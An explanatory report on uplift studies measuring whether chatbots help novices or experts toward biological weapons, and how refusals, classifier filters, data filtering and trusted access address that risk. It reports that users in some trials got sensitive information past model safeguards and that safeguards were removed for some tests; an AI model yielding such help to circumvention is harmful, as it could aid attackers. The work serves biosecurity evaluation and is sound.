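# How biosecurity experts judge whether chatbot safeguards address real biological misuse uplift

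## What uplift means and how it was first measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, computer programs that learn from huge collections of text, including a good deal about biology. Since at least 2023, biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks, have argued over whether these systems could help someone build a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers put stronger safeguards on some recent models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

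Biosecurity specialists disagree about whether a chatbot makes a biological attack any easier than the internet already does, and about whether filtering the chatbot's answers removes whatever help it gives.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with only existing resources, such as the internet. If a chatbot recites an alarming textbook page on a dangerous virus that the reader could have found in a minute, the uplift is close to zero. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model didn't help, and a ratio of 2 means the person did twice as well with it. If the person could do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

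Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects existing definitions of uplift and finds that they conflict. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, although its 2024 trial, described below, compares people with and without a model. The baseline for comparison is also changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for this kind of test, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with "only the internet" may be getting AI help anyway.

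Making a biological weapon takes both information and laboratory work, and a trial can test one without the other. In silico tasks are those a person does entirely on a computer, such as answering questions or planning an experiment. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle living material and chemicals. Much of wet-lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor and seldom write down. How much of this knowledge a model can supply is contested. The Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark from the nonprofit SecureBio, uses written questions about practical problems in experiments, while a trial the same year had novices work in a real laboratory.

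It also matters who gets the help. Novice uplift goes to people with little biological training, and expert uplift goes to people who already have it. There are far more novices, but experts start much closer to success. The line between the groups is partly a matter of choice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of weapons planning whose biological "non-experts" had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. That is a low bar, but it still requires much more training than a random member of the public is likely to have.

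### What the safeguards do

Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. The knowledge usually remains in the model, so users sometimes find ways to get at it.

A classifier filter is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can update the filter without retraining the chatbot, but the filter only works while the chatbot runs on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a filter.

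Training-data filtering removes dangerous text before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The resulting models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. This makes the method attractive for open-weight models, which developers can't control after release.

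Trusted access gives verified researchers biological help that the developer blocks for the general public. The developer can simply switch off a filter for approved accounts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. They can then remove those parameters from the public model and keep a complete copy for trusted users.

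Any of these can work as designed and still leave the risk where it was. A filter addresses real uplift only under three conditions:

- The model gives help that matters, on a step where the attacker would otherwise fail or lose a lot of time.
- The filter blocks that help, and not just the questions that sound alarming.
- The attacker has no equally good substitute, such as an open-weight model, a published paper or a knowledgeable colleague.

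Most disputes in this field are about one of these conditions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another. The early trials mainly tested whether models give help that matters.

### RAND's red-team study

The first published comparison of planning with and without a chatbot came from RAND in January 2024. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers, an exercise known as red-teaming. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of them had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The report does not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

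The suggested team consisted of a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience, so the trial did not cleanly measure uplift for either novices or experts.

Four biologists rated the plans' biological feasibility and four security specialists rated their operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then combined the two ratings into a viability score by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 2 and 8 gets √(2 × 8) = 4, where an ordinary average would give 5. They intended the lower score because a plan must be feasible in both respects, and excellent logistics cannot make up for unworkable biology.

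| Viability score (1–9) | Internet only | Internet + LLM A | Internet + LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, averaging 3.30 compared with 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

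With 12 teams, this is weak evidence either way. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would need a sample ten times larger. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published test statistic, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The trial therefore cannot exclude a gain of 0.8 points, which would be an improvement of more than a fifth on the baseline of 3.52. But it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for teams like these.

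No plan reached the satisfactory band, which starts at 7. The trial also covered only planning, not laboratory work. In its published abstract, RAND reported no measurable change in the risk of an attack, which a planning exercise cannot establish. Walsh (2024) made this criticism of RAND's public statements in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in their conclusions, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND has since published a much more worried view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users.

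Three extra teams, outside the main comparison, produced the widest spread of scores. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last of all 15 teams despite having a language model. The third, highly experienced with language models but not with biology, came top with 5.24. Only four judges rated its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, so its score should be discounted. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the team appears to have earned its biology score by reading the academic literature carefully, with little help from the chatbot.

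Mouton and colleagues also cite history as evidence that biological attacks are hard whatever tools the attacker has. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database, 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.017%, though the report gives 0.0001 percent, apparently because someone did not convert the fraction to a percentage. Attackers without chatbots produced nearly all of that record, so it is weak evidence about what chatbots might change.

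### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, then its leading model. Everyone worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five written research tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from.

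With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, or whether answers included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI warned that the completeness gain might partly reflect language models' tendency to give exhaustive answers. GPT-4 did not save either group time, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

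The argument over that last finding is about a statistical correction. When researchers run many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so statisticians often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures on each of five tasks in two groups of people. If all 50 combinations count as separate tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 falls to 0.001. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its write-up that a single test of total accuracy, with no correction, would have been significant.

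Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, focused on the footnote. He argued that the correction suits studies that test many hypotheses in search of any effect, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He added that failing to find an effect in groups of 25 does not prove there is none.

He is right on both counts, though some of his supporting evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he likens to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also highlights one task on which 4 of 25 experts with the model reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six, and the correction exists to prevent people from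 picking out the most striking task in this way.

The small groups are a bigger problem than the correction. With 25 people in each group, a model has to raise the average by roughly 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between individuals) to have a four-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result without the correction. With a threshold of 0.001, the increase has to be about 1.1 standard deviations. A trial this size would probably detect a model that turned mediocre answers into excellent ones, but it would often miss a modest improvement, which might be enough for someone who was already close to succeeding.

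There is no consensus on what to do about this. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections and much larger samples, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made the same point about relative harm in its own write-up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small wet-lab pilot, suggests dropping the hypothesis test and describing how people's behaviour changes. For decisions about safeguards, the range of effects consistent with a trial's data is probably more useful than whether the result was significant. Even then, someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)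 still lists practical thresholds as future work.

Larger planning trials have followed. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology, and found no material uplift in the biological plans. They counted a gain as material only if it survived a Bonferroni correction, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Again, the participants did not carry out their plans.

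### Capability or permission

Both 2024 trials tested models from mid-2023, several generations behind those on sale in late 2026, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. How the trials handled safeguards still matters, because it limits what anyone can conclude from them about filters.

RAND's teams used chatbots with the safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to ordinary searching. Their scores were similar to those of the internet-only teams, as one would expect if they mostly ended up using the internet. RAND's null result therefore reflects both what the model could do and what its developer permitted it to answer. Refusals can't fully explain the result, since LLM B answered more readily and its teams scored lower, perhaps because its answers were unreliable and took time to check. But Mouton and colleagues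 acknowledged that they did not test a model without guardrails.

OpenAI gave the experts in its study a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, but for security reasons it gave the students the standard version. By one automated count, refusals or technical errors occurred in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students spent a good part of their time trying to get past the safeguards. The research version also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists and giving more figures.

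GPT-4 might have helped experts more than novices, but the difference between 0.88 and 0.25 doesn't prove it. The experts had both more training and a less restricted model, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. OpenAI cautioned against comparing the groups, partly because its students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

Neither RAND nor OpenAI ran a trial that could measure how much uplift safeguards remove. Such a trial would have to randomly assign similar people to three groups: internet only, the model with its safeguards, and the same model without them. The difference in results between the unrestricted-model group and the internet-only group would show how much uplift the model can provide, and the difference between the two model groups would show how much of it the safeguards remove.

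## The view that laboratory work is the main barrier

Some biosecurity specialists doubt that better chatbot answers would bring an attacker much closer to a weapon. They think most would-be attackers lack hands-on skill, materials, equipment and money, none of which a chatbot supplies.

An example with invented numbers shows why this argument is serious. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 5% chance of getting the laboratory work right, and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and equipment. If the attack needs all three, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.25%. Even a chatbot that always gave perfect information would only raise the 50% to 100%, which would double the chance of success to 0.5%.

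But this assumes the chatbot helps only with information. If it can also work out why an experiment failed, the 5% rises too, and it has far more room to rise. The argument therefore depends on how much laboratory skill a model can teach.

### NTI and Pannu on the barriers

In October 2023, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, based on interviews with more than 30 specialists. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) concluded that without safeguards, a malicious person with little biological training could use a chatbot to learn about dangerous pathogens. That person would still need funding, infrastructure, materials and the tacit knowledge to work successfully in a laboratory. Carter and colleagues also warned that chatbots can invent convincing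 false information, which beginners struggle to notice.

They still wanted safeguards, mainly guardrails for AI models such as testing for dangerous capabilities, limits on harmful outputs and controls on access. This is consistent with their list of barriers. Someone can believe that laboratory work stops most attackers today and still want guardrails, because barriers can fall and one successful attack could be catastrophic.

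NTI's later work suggests that some of these barriers are falling. For the first edition of its *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a regular forecast of where AI in biology is heading, NTI researchers consulted 21 experts in late 2025. Teran introduced the scan for NTI in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, writing that automated laboratories, including "cloud labs" that customers operate remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. By the second edition, in spring 2026, there were also trial results, which Teran (2026) summarised as showing that AI does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on work but helps substantially with computational biology. NTI has therefore changed its view of how long laboratory work will require skilled people more than its view of how much chatbots can help with that work.

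Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a House subcommittee in December 2025, speaking for herself. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) used the phrase "digital-to-physical barrier" for gene synthesis, the step at which companies turn a digital sequence into physical genetic material, and asked Congress to regulate it. She said that robotic equipment is reducing the expertise and labour that each step of laboratory work requires, and warned that AI uplift increases the number of people capable of carrying out an attack. So she agrees that the physical stage is a good place to stop an attacker, but she puts more weight on materials than on skill.

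### The argument from past weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks specialists have too often predicted that new technology would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that analysts have expected this of one technology after another since the 1980s. She argues that access to technology was never the main obstacle.

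Her best evidence is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute's scientists sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not at first make the weapon. Production took five years, and the staff learned what they were missing only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three additional years of experiments. The Soviets had similar trouble when they moved a smallpox weapon to a new facility.

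She sees a chatbot's instructions as another written protocol. A novice can't spot errors in them, and even correct instructions don't give the reader manual skill or the judgement to adapt them to a different laboratory. Some skills are unconscious, so experts can't write them down, and others belong to a team and are lost when it breaks up. She adds that turning a biological agent into a weapon also requires production in quantity, stabilisation and dissemination, each of which needs its own expertise. Both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes failed at intermediate stages.

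The Soviet cases are strong evidence that written instructions can be inadequate even for a state's own production staff. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a written protocol can't answer questions. A model that suggests why an experiment failed from a photograph provides help somewhere between that of a manual and that of a visiting colleague, and the historical cases don't show how close it comes to the colleague's. Her cases also come from states that wanted large quantities of weapons, and a smaller attack might not need every stage she lists.

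Brent and McKelvey reject the argument from tacit knowledge, partly because a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do such work, but it is a single case from chemistry and doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't call AI harmless, but she wants governments to rely first on export controls and on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. She wants any AI rules to be based on observing what people can do with the tools. Two groups have now observed this with novices in a laboratory.

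### The Los Alamos pilot

The smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, its users would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

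The observations are more useful than the score. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. In *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a scientist at the University of Virginia argues that written tests tend to reward plausible answers, but a confident mistake in the lab can waste hours.

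### The Active Site trial

The main evidence comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About 80% were undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines.

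Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no protocols. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though Hong and colleagues kept them separate for safety. Participants also had a warm-up task in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA. The scientists judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

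The models ran without classifier filters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the trial. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain a weak result here, unlike in RAND's 2024 study. But because the trial had no filtered group for comparison, it can't measure how much a filter would reduce uplift.

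Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). The table combines success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with ratios that Hong and colleagues calculated. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
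|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% with models against 63% without), though Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

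So few people finished that the main result is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they designed after seeing the results. It estimates that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 language models. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the trial can't rule out a doubling.

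Results for smaller steps within the tasks point in the same direction. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the model group than the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the steps follow one another and a person who gets ahead early tends to be counted again at every later step.

### What held the novices back

The trial partly fits the view that laboratory work is the main barrier. Hong and colleagues removed most of the barriers on NTI's list by simplifying some of the tasks and giving participants free use of a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, pay for and set up. Roughly 94% of the novices still failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them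 things that text did not.

Other results fit this view less well. Cell culture was expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Participants did much worse at cloning, where part of the difficulty was in planning, because they had to analyse sequences and choose the right DNA fragments and reagents. The models often got these tasks wrong. Participants using the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. A better model could fix that kind of mistake without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

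The successes were also concentrated in a few people. If the three core tasks had been independent, the internet-only success rates would imply that about 1.2% of that group (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), or one person, would complete all three, but five did. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and some novices also seem to have been much better at the work than others. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture more clearly than access to a model did. This matters for biosecurity because an average reveals little about the most capable novices, who are the most likely to succeed in an attack.

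### How forecasters took the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before anyone knew it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

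The virologists' main error was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed at all. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by about a third, a smaller relative gain than the other groups expected and close to the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. With 17 people the overestimate could be noise, but it is what one would expect if much of a virologist's skill is tacit, because people who no longer notice what they know will underestimate how hard the work is without it.

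The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a small change for a result that surprised most of them, though it is still a cut of a third. There are good reasons it was not larger. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach a novice, and deliberate attacks could also come from trained people, whom the trial did not study.

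If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Parry and colleagues note that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions may be too low.

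### Replies to the trial

The most damaging objection is that the trial tested old models. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. All of these are now several generations behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Hong and colleagues themselves say that newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and such errors were one of the things that held back the cloning task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) was still citing the trial in September 2026 as evidence on novices in the laboratory. The trial is a baseline for measuring later models, but it is poor evidence about what a novice could do with the best model in December 2026.

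Eight weeks is also a short time. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the techniques at home, while an attacker could take a year and read every night. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who got further through the steps might have finished if they had had more time, which would favour the model group. That is plausible, but extra time would also have helped the internet-only group, and nobody has tested which group would gain more.

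About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. METR argues that a trial like this measures the model and its user together, so it may understate how much the same model could help a more practised user. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. A novice-uplift trial should also reflect novices' lack of skill with the models, provided that real attackers would be equally unskilled, but a motivated attacker might practise more than a paid student volunteer.

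METR still concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But it advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because filters take months to develop and using them early gives developers time to reduce how many legitimate scientific questions the filters block.

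## The view that models already give expert-level help

Some biosecurity specialists think chatbots can now tell an attacker why an experiment failed and what to try next. A student in a university laboratory usually gets that advice from someone more experienced, but an attacker working in secret has nobody else to ask. These specialists agree that a lack of laboratory skill stops most people, but they think much of that skill is good advice, and the best models now give better answers than virologists on written tests of practical virology.

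### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

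SecureBio says the test measures tacit knowledge because the questions cover problems people get stuck on, and the answers are hard to look up. It says the models do well because they have combined fragments scattered across papers, online forums and patents. A virologist who never saw those fragments would have to learn the same things from colleagues.

SecureBio gave virologists test questions that matched their own specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

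The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements and a person judges each independently, being right about 78% of the time on single statements gives a fully correct answer about 23% of the time (0.78⁶), which is roughly the virologists' score. Being right 87% of the time is enough to match o3. The gap in knowledge is real, but smaller than the gap in scores suggests.

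The answer key is the agreed view of a few virologists, so the low average partly reflects disagreement among experts. SecureBio concludes that models are good at finding the expert consensus, which is useful to anyone who needs advice. But it noticed some cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and it isn't always clear which was right.

The VCT gets so much attention partly because it stayed difficult for longer than other tests. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models had largely mastered most of the published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. VCT scores have kept rising since then:

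| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and reported that it outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest figure and places Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about the same level. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain its result. However, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. The scores for both Astra models leave out questions they refused,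 so they measure what the models know, not what a member of the public can get from them.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott drew the boldest conclusion from the original results, in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They argue that the risk has been low because only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had the necessary skills, and they didn't want to cause a pandemic. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that if hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a chatbot, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. Their argument holds only if getting the advice gives a person the skill, which a test of the model alone can't establish.

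### Putting tacit knowledge into words

Brent and McKelvey think the distinction between advice and skill is weaker than it looks. By their definition, tacit knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they then break the supposed tacit-knowledge barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each.

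Brent and McKelvey use a Norwegian bomb-maker with no formal scientific training as their model. Written instructions alone weren't enough for him. He also had to work around practical constraints, choose between alternatives and repeatedly find out why something had failed. Brent and McKelvey argue that language can convey all of this, and that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology procedure and judged the models' guidance accurate.

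Brent and McKelvey's findings and RAND's 2024 study seem to conflict, but they could both be correct because they measured different things. In the 2024 study, Mouton and colleagues compared attack plans from teams with and without a chatbot. They also reported that the chatbots' worrying answers generally matched what was readily available on the internet. Brent and McKelvey tested whether a model's guidance on laboratory work was accurate, but had no comparison group. Accurate guidance provides no uplift if the user could have found it anyway. They also used models about a year newer than those in the 2024 study.

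The bomb-maker is an awkward example for a claim about AI, because he learned what he needed from the internet before chatbots. His case suggests that written information can be enough for a very determined person. A better argument would be that he had to solve his problems alone, and that a model could speed this up enough for less persistent people to succeed. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with models can't show whether that happens.

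The VCT results support the claim that much troubleshooting knowledge has been written down, since models could hardly have learned so much of it otherwise. They don't settle whether the same is true of manual technique, or of the unconscious skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

### Novices with models against experts without them

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, then tested whether people can use the models' knowledge. Their trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

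Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were right about 3.4 times as often. That is still a very large gain, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

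Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for the virologists. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, as they would at work. Only ten novices took the written tests. They had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks, usually one each.

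The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. A more practised user could therefore get more out of the same models, but a model's own score doesn't reliably predict what a beginner will achieve with it. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

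Models gave no advantage on one benchmark, a virology design problem for which everyone received the key research paper. People scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper, not find it, though refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected this benchmark. If they are right, models helped on other benchmarks partly by finding the right source, and would help an attacker who already knew the literature less.

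The trial's most quoted figure is that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, including people who didn't mention the subject. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections. The VCT also leaves out the most hazardous material, so a filter aimed at the worst requests might have let many of its questions through. The figure supports a serious criticism of ordinary refusals in early 2025, but is weak evidence about the filters on models in late 2026.

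### What the companies did with this evidence

Anthropic had already run trials of whether models help novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that these found notable uplift for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small can justify a precaution but can't reliably estimate how much a model helps.

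Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat or can complete the whole engineering process without a person. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI rated High in biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices this kind of help, but it turned on the associated safeguards.

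OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed much the same reasoning a year later. The company considered learning wet-lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main obstacles for novices, so it compared the model with experts on four written tests. Because the model refused some questions it might have been able to answer, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct.

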